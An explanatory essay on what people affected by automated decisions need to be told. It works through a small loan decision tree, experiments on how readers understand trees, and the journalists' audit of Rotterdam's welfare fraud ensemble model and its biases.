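# Explaining automated decisions to the people they affect: why a drawing of a decision tree is not enough, and what can be given instead

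## What an affected person needs from an explanation

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, wholly or in its decisive part. Banks use such systems to refuse loans, and public offices use them to pick people out for fraud checks. The person affected often sees only the result. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) try to supply the reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but it does not define that phrase.

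*What to explain when explaining is difficult* (Asghari, Birner et al., 2021) came out of a five-day workshop in September 2021 at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. It proposes that people should at least learn enough to see whether a decision "might be in violation of their rights". It adds that showing someone "a graphical representation of a highly complex decision tree model" makes no sense.

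They derive this from the GDPR. Its information duties protect individuals, so the information has to mean something to a person with no technical training, and has to leave that person better informed and able to appeal. The group also considered a more ambitious standard, which would start from every law that could apply to a decision (for a loan, these are data protection law, anti-discrimination law and national lending rules). They fell back on the minimum because the more ambitious explanation would have to change with every new statute and judgment, and would be hard to keep understandable. A more recent survey of the law, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion, that people should be told enough about how their data led to the result to check and contest it.

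The remark about trees, though, is a single sentence beginning "It is clear that", and no experiment supports it. It also applies only to highly complex trees, and elsewhere Asghari and colleagues write that decision trees lend themselves "comparably well" to human inspection. This leaves open where a tree becomes too complex and whether a simple one would be an adequate explanation. A tree small enough to take in all at once is a good place to start.

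### Anna's loan

A decision tree is a model that reaches a result by a series of yes-or-no questions, drawn as branches that end in results. Suppose a bank grants a loan if the applicant has at most one existing loan and, on top of that, either earns at least 2,500 euros a month or has lived at least three years at the same address. With income at the top, the tree looks like this:

- Does the applicant earn at least 2,500 euros a month?
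  - Yes. Does the applicant have at most one existing loan?
    - Yes: grant.
    - No: refuse.
  - No. Has the applicant lived at least three years at the same address?
    - No: refuse.
    - Yes. Does the applicant have at most one existing loan?
      - Yes: grant.
      - No: refuse.

Anna earns 2,100 euros, has lived at her address for five years and has two loans. Her answers are no, yes and no, and the bank refuses her.

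That series of answers is Anna's path. It is a local explanation, which explains why the model gave one person a particular result. The whole drawing is a global explanation, which explains how the model behaves for everyone. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) points out that if no path has more than *d* questions, the whole tree can contain up to $2^d - 1$. Anna's tree has a depth of three and contains four questions out of a possible seven. At a depth of ten, she would answer at most ten questions, but the drawing could contain 1,023. The complaint about highly complex trees therefore applies to the full drawing at a much smaller depth than it does to the path.

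Banks may prefer larger trees because they are generally more accurate on complex tasks, according to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). Banks can also use a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds, into one score. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) notes that ensembles are often the most accurate models for data in tables, although a well-optimised single tree can come close. In an ensemble of hundreds of trees, Anna's case would follow a path through each tree, and no single path would explain her refusal.

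A large decision tree can also hide a simple rule. Suppose the bank only wanted applicants whose savings exceed their debts. A tree that compares one item at a time with a fixed number can only approximate that rule, with a long series of questions (savings above 1,000 euros? debts below 1,000? savings above 2,000?). Anyone can trace a path through the tree, but the path doesn't show that the bank is comparing savings with debts. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) uses the geometric version of this example, a boundary along the line y = x, and concludes that the resulting large set of rules is about as informative to a human as the weights in a neural network.

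### Why a true path can mislead

Leo Breiman, one of the statisticians who developed decision trees, wrote in 2001 that trees "rate an A+" on interpretability. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) quotes this as typical of a long-standing belief and contrasts it with the later finding that a path through a tree can contain any number of questions that made no difference to the decision.

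Anna's path has this defect. Her two loans are enough for a refusal at any income and any address. But the path tests income first, and hers is below the threshold, so she will probably conclude that she was refused because she earns too little.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, make the point exact. Write $\kappa$ for the model, $v$ for a person's data and $c$ for the result. A set $X$ of data items is sufficient for the result if

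$$\forall x:\ [\,x_i = v_i \text{ for every } i \in X\,] \Rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

A set of items is sufficient if the result stays the same whenever those items keep the person's own values, whatever values the other items take. A sufficient set is an explanation if removing any item from it would break that guarantee. For Anna, the set contains only the number of loans, so two of the three questions on her path are redundant.

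Izza and colleagues found redundant questions on between 55% and 75% of the paths even in published trees that algorithms had optimised to be small. In one of these, a tree for tic-tac-toe, two answers on a five-question path settled the result. Izza and colleagues also prove that for some rules, every accurate tree has redundant questions. If a bank refuses everyone who shows any one of ten warning signs, then every accurate tree has a path on which an applicant answers ten questions although the last answer alone was enough for a refusal.

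The order of the questions can also mislead. The question at the top of a drawing may be there only because of how the algorithm builds trees, but a reader will naturally take it for the most important one. If the question about loans is moved to the top of Anna's tree, the tree shrinks to three questions, and Anna is refused after the first because she has more than one loan. Every applicant still gets the same result as before. McTavish and colleagues call such trees predictively equivalent, and they are common. Using American data on whether people were arrested within two years of leaving prison, the researchers collected all the trees that performed nearly as well as the best one, about 12,800 in total. After they merged the trees that always gave the same results, about 2,100 remained.

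They propose ignoring the order of the tests and listing the sufficient reasons for refusal. Anna's bank refuses anyone who has two or more loans, and anyone who both earns under 2,500 euros and has lived under three years at the same address. These two conditions cover every refusal and are easier to use than the picture, though the list for a big tree would also be long. The list also includes reasons that an applicant's path through the tree can leave out. Suppose someone has Anna's income and loans but has lived only one year at the same address. That applicant's path ends after the income and address tests, so it doesn't include the loans. Two years later the applicant meets the address requirement, but the bank refuses again because of the loans.

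Every step in Anna's path is true, so the path is faithful, but it is not very comprehensible to her. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Comprehensibility is how well the intended reader can understand and use the explanation, measured by what the reader can then do. Both differ from plausibility, which is how convincing the reader finds the explanation. "You earn too little" would convince Anna, for example, but it is false. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg for the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility.

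*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) suggests testing whether an explanation is faithful by checking whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Someone told "refused because of two loans" will correctly predict that a pay rise would not have helped, while someone told "refused because of low income" will wrongly predict that it would have. Someone who sees only the path through the decision tree could make either prediction.

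The two standards can conflict. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, describes a double bind. Explanations that expose a model's internals risk becoming a "transparency gloss" that is correct but doesn't help with the task at hand, while explanations in the form people like are useful and persuasive but may have little to do with how the model got its result.

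### Four questions to ask of any explanation

A person may want an explanation in order to contest a decision or to seek recourse. Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong or unlawful and should be reversed. Recourse means taking the decision as valid and changing one's own circumstances to get a better result next time, as Anna would if she paid off a loan and applied again. The usual tool for recourse is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different about a person for the result to change. For example, the bank would have approved Anna's application if she had had one loan fewer.

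The right to see whether one's rights were violated is part of contesting a decision, but it need not mean proof. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that is enough to overturn a decision from evidence that is enough to start a review. They adopt the second, lower standard, which is a serious possibility of error. The word "might" in the Humboldt report's minimum fits that standard well.

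Someone in Anna's position needs answers to four questions:

1. Were the data right and lawfully used?
2. Which of them decided the result?
3. Did a protected characteristic, or a proxy for one, work against the person?
4. Is the account true of the system that decided?

Suppose the bank sends Anna the drawn tree and nothing else.

The drawing shows Anna which three items of data the bank uses, and by running her own details through it she can work out that the bank must have counted at least two loans. It does not show the figures the bank held on her, where they came from, or whether the bank was entitled to them. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, list common errors in such figures: an out-of-date job status, a duplicate entry in a credit history, a court record belonging to someone else with the same name. They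 also show which errors are worth contesting. If the bank recorded Anna's income as 2,100 euros when she earns 2,600, the correction doesn't change the decision, but if she repaid one of the two loans last spring, the correction turns the refusal into an approval. Freiesleben and colleagues regard an error that changes the decision as a sufficient ground for reversal on the bank's own terms, since a bank that resisted would have to doubt its own model.

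This gives Anna a practical reason to ask what decided the result. With some work, she can find out by leaving her own path, imagining a higher income, following the other branch and noticing that it also ends in a refusal. That is feasible with four questions on the page but hopeless with 1,023, and there is no such page for an ensemble. For ensembles, a common substitute is feature attribution, which assigns each item of input data a share of the model's output. A bank could also avoid the problem by using a scorecard, a model that adds up points for each criterion.

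A protected characteristic is a trait, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids unequal treatment. Anna can see that none of the questions mentions one, but proxies are harder to check for. A proxy is an item of data that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two go together. Huang and Grote give the example of American postcodes, which stand in for race in segregated cities. Years at the same address could be a proxy for ethnic origin, since recent immigrants will often fail that question, but Anna passed it. The income threshold could weigh more heavily on women, but income did not decide her case. To find out whether the remaining question, about the number of loans, works against some group, she would need to know who tends to have two loans and how reliably those people repay. A drawing of a tree doesn't contain these figures, so she can rule out only the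 open use of a protected characteristic.

Anna has only the bank's word that the drawing describes the system that decided her case. The bank may use an ensemble and have sent her a surrogate model, a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. Or it may have sent last year's tree. Either drawing would look as orderly as the real one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a loan applicant with a similar problem, who cannot tell whether the bank's model behaves in the regular way she imagines. They would require the provider to state what she can and cannot conclude from an explanation. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) instead proposes letting people test decisions themselves. Its example is an applicant who is told that the reasons were a short credit history and a high ratio of debt to income, but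 who still has no means of challenging them. Under its proposal, Anna could resubmit her case with one loan instead of two and see whether the decision changes.

One advantage of the full drawing over a bare reason is that it shows what the bank doesn't ask about. Nothing in Anna's tree concerns missed payments, so if she has repaid every instalment on time for ten years, the bank has not taken that into account. Freiesleben and colleagues count such neglected evidence among the grounds that can overturn a decision. General information about a system can therefore help a person whose loan application has failed, although Asghari and colleagues write that it does not. In their own table of who needs what, they write that individuals should be able to get a global explanation too.

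### Different readers, different explanations

The same table shows why so many explanations suit someone other than Anna. Developers want to verify and improve a model, so they need an explanation of the whole model at every stage of its life. A large drawing of a decision tree may suit them well. Asghari and colleagues observe that most explanation methods are designed with developers in mind.

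Officials and bank staff who work with a system's results need training in its limits before they start, and then a reason for the result in each case. Without that reason, a human check can become a formality. The Humboldt report cites a Polish study of employment offices where a system sorted job seekers into categories. Staff could overrule the system, and did so in 0.58% of cases.

Representatives, such as advice centres and campaign groups, need the global account and the results of any tests for bias. Those results would provide the figures on groups that Anna lacks. HIIG's *Why explainable AI needs such a thing as Society* (2022), a follow-up article, describes the affected person's needs more narrowly: to know whether a system was involved at all, what in their own case led to the result, and perhaps what would have changed it. Documents about how a system was developed cannot replace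 this information. The report's corresponding author, Vincent Hofmann, concedes in HIIG's *Explaining AI* (2022) that documentation alone is unlikely to enable anyone to appeal.

The table in the Humboldt report suggests satisfaction questionnaires and experiments for checking whether an explanation has worked for an affected person. The questionnaires are weaker, because Anna could be satisfied with "you earn too little", spend a year getting a better-paid job, and then be refused again for having two loans.

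## Experiments in which people read decision trees

Experiments with readers can test the Humboldt report's remark that a complex tree makes no sense to the people it affects. Whether a tree makes sense depends on what the reader is trying to do with it. Anna could trace her own answers through the bank's tree to the refusal, predict a result, such as what the bank would do if she earned more, or try to judge whether the refusal was justified. Researchers have tested the first two tasks much more than the third, and some studies only asked people for their opinions.

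### What lay people said about a two-question tree

In *EUCA*, a framework for designing explanations for people without technical training, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) describe in detail how lay people react to a decision tree. They recruited 32 adults aged 19 to 73 around Vancouver, through posters in libraries and community centres and online notices. Half were women, and none had technical knowledge of machine learning. In interviews averaging a little over an hour, the participants imagined using AI for decisions with real stakes: setting a price for their house, checking their risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car, or studying for a biology exam with software that recognises birds.

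The researchers then laid out cards with twelve kinds of information about the AI. One card showed a decision tree. Others showed written rules, similar cases, the system's accuracy, or a bar chart of how much weight each factor had. The researchers went through the cards and answered questions, then asked participants to pick, rank and combine the most useful cards. The cards contained placeholder content, so participants did not read a real model.

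Participants liked that the tree showed a process. One called it "the most logical one", and others used the neighbouring branches to see how a different answer would have changed the result. Although the tree described the whole model, many participants went straight to the branch that applied to them. One wanted the card to mark "my own position" so they could trace the features of the house from there.

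The tree had only two questions, yet some participants called it confusing or said it contained too much information. One thought it looked like a program running and wanted to hide it behind an icon. Two participants who were pricing their house, including the one who had called the tree the most logical, said it would be a poor way to explain the estimate to their family. This would matter to Anna, who may well want to show her refusal to a relative or an adviser.

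But not all of these complaints apply to loan decisions, which are based on figures, as house price estimates are. Every remark about confusion that Jin and colleagues quote comes from the bird task, in which the AI sorts photographs. They also report that in the image tasks, quite a few participants ignored the branches and looked only at the highlighted parts of the picture. One participant in the house task had the opposite complaint, that two questions left too wide a range of prices, and wanted to click to open more branches.

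The interviews also can't show whether anyone read the tree correctly. All 32 participants took easily to the bars showing the weight of each factor, but some then treated the bars as advice. One saw that body weight counted for more than exercise and decided to eat differently rather than go to the gym every day, although the bars show only patterns in the data, not what causes diabetes. People can misread an explanation they find clear, so participants may have misread the tree too, whether they liked it or not.

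### Tests with right and wrong answers

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, gave 69 people classification trees and asked them questions that had correct answers. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and reptiles, a subject the researchers chose because everyone knows it. Each tree had between 3 and 11 leaves, which are the results at the ends of the branches, and some questions required reading seven levels down. Before each task, respondents read instructions and had to get a practice question right. All 69 did the first task, and 52 did the rest.

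| Task | What the reader had to do | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Use the tree to find the class of an animal from a list of its traits | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Say which traits would have to change, which would have to stay and which were irrelevant for the animal to end up in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
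| Discover | Find the unusual trait of a minority within a class, such as birds that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Classifying an animal is the same task as following Anna's path, and people had almost no trouble with it. Deeper questions took longer, but accuracy did not fall. The explain task is closer to predicting a result, because the reader has to imagine the animal with different traits, as Anna would imagine herself with a higher income. People got about one in eight of these answers wrong.

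None of the four tasks involved judging whether a result was justified. In the validating task, respondents only had to compare the tree with a statement that the researchers supplied. The discover task perhaps comes closest, because respondents had to scan the branches without knowing in advance what to look for, as a reader would have to do to notice that a bank's tree treats some group of applicants oddly. More than a quarter of the answers to that task were wrong. The comparison is loose, though, because respondents could spot a flightless bird without having a view on fairness.

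The respondents also had more relevant training than ordinary applicants. They were AI researchers at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, and staff and students of informatics at the University of Rijeka in Croatia. The students had all taken a course in data mining. They classified animals nearly as accurately as the experts, but scored 83% on the explain task against the experts' 96%, and 64% on the discover task against 89%. Lay readers would probably do worse still, so the figures in the table look like upper limits for them.

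Piltaver and colleagues studied what makes a tree hard to read and found that the most important factor was how far down the reader has to go for the answer. In the classify task, one more level significantly increased the time taken in 13 of 18 comparisons and the perceived difficulty in 16. The number of leaves correlated with people's ratings of whole trees at 0.97, but it mattered little when the answer was near the top, so a large tree is a burden mainly for readers who need all of it.

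Wording and layout also mattered. Respondents rated a plain-text tree as much harder to understand than a diagram, and they preferred trees with meaningful names to those with meaningless ones. People were slower and less accurate when they had to check a negated statement, and negation did more harm than extra leaves or levels. A bank could therefore make even a small tree hard to understand by using internal codes and phrases like "not fewer than".

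*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) reports an earlier experiment with less experienced readers, business students who had never worked with any of the formats tested. It compared trees with written rules and with decision tables, which are grids that list combinations of answers with a result for each. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model and decided whether two models were equivalent. Anna would face that last task if the bank sent her a second tree with the questions in another order. The results, measured by accuracy, speed and confidence, favoured tables in which every case matches exactly one entry.

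Some comparisons have favored trees. In *A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree* (Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues, 1992), people working out investment strategies did better with a tree than with a table. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), whose work Piltaver and colleagues build on, asked 50 students to compare pairs of models, and the students found trees easier to understand than rules. Jin and colleagues tried a card that set out rules as a table, but dropped it after the first five interviews because participants found it hard to interpret.

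The best format seems to depend on the task. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) reviews this older research and describes an experiment in which readers did better with structured if-then text than with either trees or tables when they had to find the conditions that lead to a given action. A loan applicant who wants to know what would lead to approval has this task.

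Yuan and colleagues also ran an experiment with a redesigned tree diagram, in which all conditions on the same item of data line up. Their 24 volunteers had never seen such a diagram, but they carried out non-trivial tasks with very high accuracy. The software is for data scientists who want to inspect a model, so the tasks were not those an applicant would face. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that branching diagrams are inherently unreadable. The age of some of these experiments is not a serious objection, since small decision trees and their readers have not changed much.

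### Putting the path into words

A bank could also skip the drawing and describe the path in a sentence or two. Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) wrote software that does this (*Influence of Context on Users’ Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*). For one patient, the text said the AI had learned from the data that men between 43 and 60 with high total cholesterol and borderline HDL cholesterol are at high risk of a coronary event. The trees in their first of two experiments had more than 40 nodes (questions and results together), yet the plain texts averaged 29 words.

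In that experiment, 83 participants played the director of a childcare centre or a sales representative at a telecommunications company. They guessed what the AI would predict, saw the prediction, and compared the plain text with a longer one that addressed what they might have expected. One of the longer texts said that although children with good current childcare usually go on the waiting list, they almost always get a place if their health is average and their parents' employment is challenging.

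In the childcare setting, participants preferred the longer text 112 times and the plain one 45 times. In the telecommunications setting, they preferred the longer text 117 times and the plain one 78 times, but the preference appeared only when the prediction differed from the participant's guess. An applicant who expected a loan but was refused is in the same position, and a bare list of the conditions on the path doesn't address that expectation. Length may explain part of the preference, since the longer texts had about twice as many words. It can't explain all of it, because some kinds of longer text did no better than the plain ones.

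In the second experiment, 89 participants imagined being a patient, read the plain text and chose follow-up questions. The researchers gave them three goals in turn: to understand the prediction, to change it or to keep it. Overall, participants most often chose to ask which changes would lead to a different prediction. When the goal was to change the prediction, they rated the usefulness of that answer at 6.27 out of 7, compared with 5.12 for the plain account of the path.

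These results are also ratings. Maruf and colleagues used control questions to exclude careless participants but did not test whether the texts helped anyone predict what the tree would do next. The participants were playing roles and did not know that the AI was a decision tree.

One of the texts also shows that an answer can describe the tree accurately and still do harm. When the patient with high cholesterol asks what would happen if he started smoking, he is told that the prediction would stay the same, because cigarettes make no difference given his age, sex and cholesterol. That is true of the tree but would be bad medical advice. A reader who notices the problem has a reason to doubt the model, and has begun to judge whether its results are justified. But the doubt comes from what the reader already knows about smoking, and few loan applicants know as much about credit risk.

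### Why a highlighted path can mislead

Suppose the bank does what the participants in Vancouver wanted and sends Anna the drawing with her own branch in red. She sees three conditions: an income below 2,500 euros, at least three years at the same address, and more than one loan. The first two are unnecessary, and she can confirm this by checking every branch open to someone with two loans:

- If the income is at least 2,500 euros, the next question is about loans, and the bank refuses.
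- If the income is lower and the applicant has lived at the address for less than three years, the bank refuses.
- If the income is lower and the applicant has lived there for at least three years, the next question is about loans, and the bank refuses.

There are no other branches, so two loans are enough for a refusal. Her income and address are not enough, because she would get the money with them if she had one loan.

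Anna needs the branches that are not in red to make this check. One participant in the interviews suggested trimming the tree to its main branches, and a bank might go further and print only the applicant's own branch. That drawing would be easier to understand, but Anna could not use it to find out which of her three conditions mattered.

For some rules, every accurate tree has unneeded conditions, so a better tree would not reliably solve the problem. Izza and colleagues prove that only a very restricted class of rules can have a tree without unneeded conditions.

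They also prove a connection between the reasons for a result and the changes that would reverse it. As before, $\kappa$ is the model, $v$ the person's data and $c$ the result. Take a set $Y$ of data items, let those items vary and hold all the others at the person's own values. Changing the items in $Y$ can reverse the result if

$$\exists x:\ [\,x_i = v_i \text{ for every } i \notin Y\,] \wedge \kappa(x) \neq c$$

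If reasons and changes are both limited to sets from which nothing can be left out, every reason shares at least one item with every change. This is because a change that altered none of the items in a reason would leave the result the same.

Anna's loans are the only reason for her refusal and the only thing she would have to change. The applicant with Anna's income and loans but only one year at the same address has two reasons for refusal, either of which would be enough: the loans, or the income together with the address. A change has to remove both reasons, so this applicant would have to reduce the loans and also either earn more or stay longer at the address. Removing unneeded conditions from this applicant's path would not help, because the path has none and leaves out the loans.

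A bank could work out all of Anna's reasons and changes with little effort. Izza and colleagues give algorithms that find a minimal reason on a path, and all the changes, in negligible time. They also recommend stating the condition on the path, such as "an income below 2,500 euros", instead of the person's own figure, such as "an income of 2,100 euros". The applicant then learns the threshold.

Their proofs and measurements concern trees, however. It is plausible that readers take the unneeded conditions for reasons, but none of the reading experiments tested this assumption directly. The explain task came close, because respondents could mark a trait as irrelevant. But Piltaver and colleagues mention that an answer took as many clicks as the branch had levels, so they seem to have counted every condition on the branch as relevant. If so, a respondent who marked an unneeded condition as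 irrelevant would have got the question wrong.

### Which trees, readers and tasks the claim fits

A tree's size is less of an obstacle to following a path than the Humboldt report's remark suggests. Trained readers followed paths of up to seven levels with hardly a mistake, and a marked branch would spare lay readers most of the search. Applying this to a "highly complex" tree means extrapolating. The largest tree that Piltaver and colleagues used had 11 leaves, while a tree with ten levels of questions can have 1,024, and they advise caution in applying their results to large trees. Since difficulty rose with both depth and number of leaves, an untrained reader would probably get little from a drawing of such a large tree.

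Predicting a result becomes difficult much sooner. Informatics students got about one answer in six wrong on the explain task, with trees small enough to fit on a screen. For lay readers, the evidence favours a short text that gives the conditions for a different result, or possibly a table, though the findings on tables conflict.

It is hard to judge from a tree of any size whether a result is justified. Even Anna's small tree leaves out the bank's data on her and the figures on groups that she would need to judge her result. None of these experiments asked readers to make such a judgement about a person, and whether people notice unfair decisions is a question for different experiments. The Humboldt report set its standard for this task, and its objection to the drawing applies even to small trees. The objection is weakest for someone who only wants to see how the bank handled their own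 case, and these experiments give no reason to refuse that person a small tree with the branch marked.

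## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model and its 500 decision trees

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a tree ensemble to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. The model computed a risk score between 0 and 1 from 315 items of data about each person. Officials ranked recipients by score and investigated about a thousand a year from the top of the list. Journalists later obtained almost everything inside the system, so we can examine how much an affected person gains when a model's whole structure becomes public.

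City staff decided whether to stop a high-scoring person's benefits after an investigation, which could itself be an ordeal. Some people only had to hand in documents such as bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes who reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

### How 500 small trees produce one score

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, analysed the system with the magazine WIRED. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes the model as a gradient boosting machine. The city trained it on the records of 12,707 people it had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule. Each tree uses up to nine yes-or-no questions to produce a number rather than a decision.

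Software builds such trees one after another:

1. Everyone starts with the same score. Since half the people in the records had broken a rule, 0.5 is the natural choice.
2. The software compares each person's score with what the investigators found. Someone who broke a rule should have had a score of 1, so the error is 0.5.
3. It builds a tree that sorts people into groups with similar errors, and gives each group a small number that moves its scores in the right direction.
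4. It adds these numbers, works out the errors that remain, and builds the next tree to reduce those.

If $h_m(x)$ is the number that tree $m$ gives a person with data $x$, the running total is $F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + h_m(x)$. The usual formula for turning the final total into a score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F_{500}(x)}}$$

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5. If the first tree adds 0.05 for the person who broke a rule, the score rises to 0.5125 and the error shrinks to 0.4875. The second tree starts from that remaining error. By the three-hundredth tree, the software is choosing whatever questions best reduce the errors left by the first 299, and nobody would have written those questions down as a rule about fraud.

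Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes a working copy of the model that the journalists put online. In one of its trees, an imaginary recipient follows a branch for people who had a first child before the age of 17.5, have lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days (about twelve and a half years), and have at most four appointment reports of a certain kind. After some further questions, the branch ends in a value of 0.0066. By the formula above, that would raise a score of 0.5 to about 0.502. If all 500 trees added the same amount, the score would reach 0.96.

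The recipient could follow this path without much trouble. A tree with nine questions has ten possible results, and the trained readers in Piltaver and colleagues' experiment coped with trees that had 11 results. But the path explains almost nothing about the score. Other trees can also use information about the address and the child, and may lower the score where this one raises it, so the recipient can't tell whether having a child young counted against them overall.

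Together the trees contain up to 4,500 questions. The working copy can also list a person's conditions in words. One such list has more than a hundred conditions, including an age between 47.5 and 64.5, more than 11.5 outgoing emails and more than 64 days with financial problems, and ends with a score of 0.6661. The list doesn't show how much each condition affected the score, or whether it raised or lowered it.

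*Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the Pulitzer Center's copy of WIRED's main article, uses a fictional single mother called Sara to illustrate a further difficulty. In a simplified tree, Sara answers questions about her relationship, children and living situation. If only her gender changes, she lands on another branch with entirely different questions. Being male can therefore raise one person's score and lower another's.

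Pepita Ceelie, a welfare recipient, tried the working copy for the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023). The city had investigated her in 2015 and again in 2021, and found no wrongdoing either time. The copy starts from an average person with a score of 0.3483. Having no plan for finding work raised the score to 0.4174, and 20 years in the same home lowered it to 0.3891. Living outside the centre raised it back above 0.4, and changing the gender from male to female raised it to 0.5123. Adding her adult son and her divorce brought her final score to 0.643.

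Ceelie learned far more from this than she would have from a path through a tree. But the size of each step in the score depended on what she had already entered. Across all the records, changing only the gender from male to female raised the average score by just under 0.02, and her own jump looks several times larger. The trees also contain no cutoff for investigation. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, so whether a score of 0.643 led to an investigation depended on everyone else's scores.

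### How the journalists found unequal treatment

The journalists made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, they could do only a partial audit with the code and documentation alone. They got the model file after months of negotiation and the prospect of a court case. The city refused to release the training data because of privacy, and sent charts summarising it instead. The file with the charts turned out to contain the records themselves, without names or postcodes.

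The journalists then ran two kinds of test, counting the top 10% of scores as high risk, as the city did. The simpler kind compared groups as they appeared in the records, such as men and women. For the other, they made two copies of the records, listed everyone as male in one and female in the other, left the rest unchanged, and scored both.

The two tests can give quite different results. In the records, parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of about 1.7. When the journalists changed everyone's data to make them the parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other characteristics associated with having children. Women's average score was 0.01 above men's in the records but almost 0.02 above it when only gender changed, so other differences had masked part of the effect of gender. In the second test, women were 1.25 times as likely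 as men to be in the high-risk group.

Language mattered more. People with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be rated high risk as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selection by language as indirect discrimination based on origin. Combining traits widened the gaps. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high risk as a single Dutch man.

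The model was also not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's figures, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, but random checks turned up a breach in about 21% of cases, which suggests that roughly two in three of the people the model picked for investigation had broken no rule.

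| Finding | Material needed |
|---|---|
| The model uses gender, language and 54 subjective assessments by caseworkers | The list of inputs |
| A caseworker's comment counts the same whether it is praise or criticism | The code and documentation |
| How one person's score changes with one trait | The model file, ready to run |
| How often each group lands in the high-risk tenth | The model file and records of real people |
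| The records include only 52 people under 27, when about 880 would be proportionate | The training data and population figures |
| How well the scores predict breaches overall | The city's evaluation |
| Whether women or poor speakers of Dutch broke the rules more often | The results of past investigations, by group |

The journalists learned what the model did by running it, so none of these findings required reading a tree. The city withheld the material they needed for the last one. This gap matters because if some group did break the rules more often, an accurate model would give its members higher scores, and equal flagging would be the wrong test. But the recorded breaches may only reflect where investigators had looked hardest.

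Rotterdam broadly accepted the findings and told the journalists that its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed which inputs the model used four times before suspending the model in 2021. It agreed that the language items were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, although it pointed out that some Dutch-born residents also have low literacy.

According to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model processed no information on nationality, age or health. This wording comes from an automatic translation, but it conflicts with the model that the city disclosed, in which age was by far the most important input and mental health problems were another. The entry is short and clear, but it would have misled residents who relied on it about what information the model used.

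### What a flagged person found out

In 2021 the city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), which concluded that citizens could not properly see what role the algorithm had played in their invitation to an investigation. Some could not even tell whether it had played one. A man whom the Pulitzer Center calls Oran received a letter about suspected fraud in February 2018. He cleared his name in June 2021, after two appeals, and got back €6,000. He still did not know why the city had picked him, so he requested his data and waited five months. His risk score turned out to be in the top 15%, but the algorithm had not selected him. The city had been checking single men, so even a perfect explanation of his score would not have told him why he was investigated.

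The city's plans for a successor would have only partly improved on this. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) acknowledges that it is hard to explain both fully and briefly to the average resident how the model works. The staff who carried out an investigation would not know how the city had selected the person they were investigating. Residents could learn from a register on the city's website that it used an algorithm, and the assessment recommended also informing the people the algorithm selected. On request, a person could find out whether the algorithm had selected them, what their score was, and how important each input was relative to the others.

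That last item, relative importance, is a global explanation, so Ceelie would learn from it that age matters most, but not that being 61 had probably lowered her score.

### Details for representatives and a short notice for the person

Neither Ceelie nor Oran could have found the evidence of unequal treatment in their own files, although it concerned them both. Finding it required records of thousands of people and the skill to analyse them. This suggests giving trained representatives, such as advice centres, unions and ombudsmen, the model, the data documentation and the test results, and giving the affected person a short notice.

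Representatives did make use of much less than that. Within days of the audit report, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) wrote to the city council to demand a halt. They relied on the auditors' finding that low literacy moved people up the list, and complained that the auditors had found no documentation of how the algorithm worked. The city suspended the model later that year, more than a year before the trees became public. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, date the end to 2023 and credit the journalists, but the register gives February 2022. The audit seems to have done more to end the system than the publication of its trees did.

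Van Schie and colleagues also argue that the city could have foreseen the bias from the list of inputs alone. The list gives good reason to suspect bias but can't confirm it, because it doesn't show how much each input affects the score. Whether someone was single, for example, was also on the list, but it made little difference to the score.

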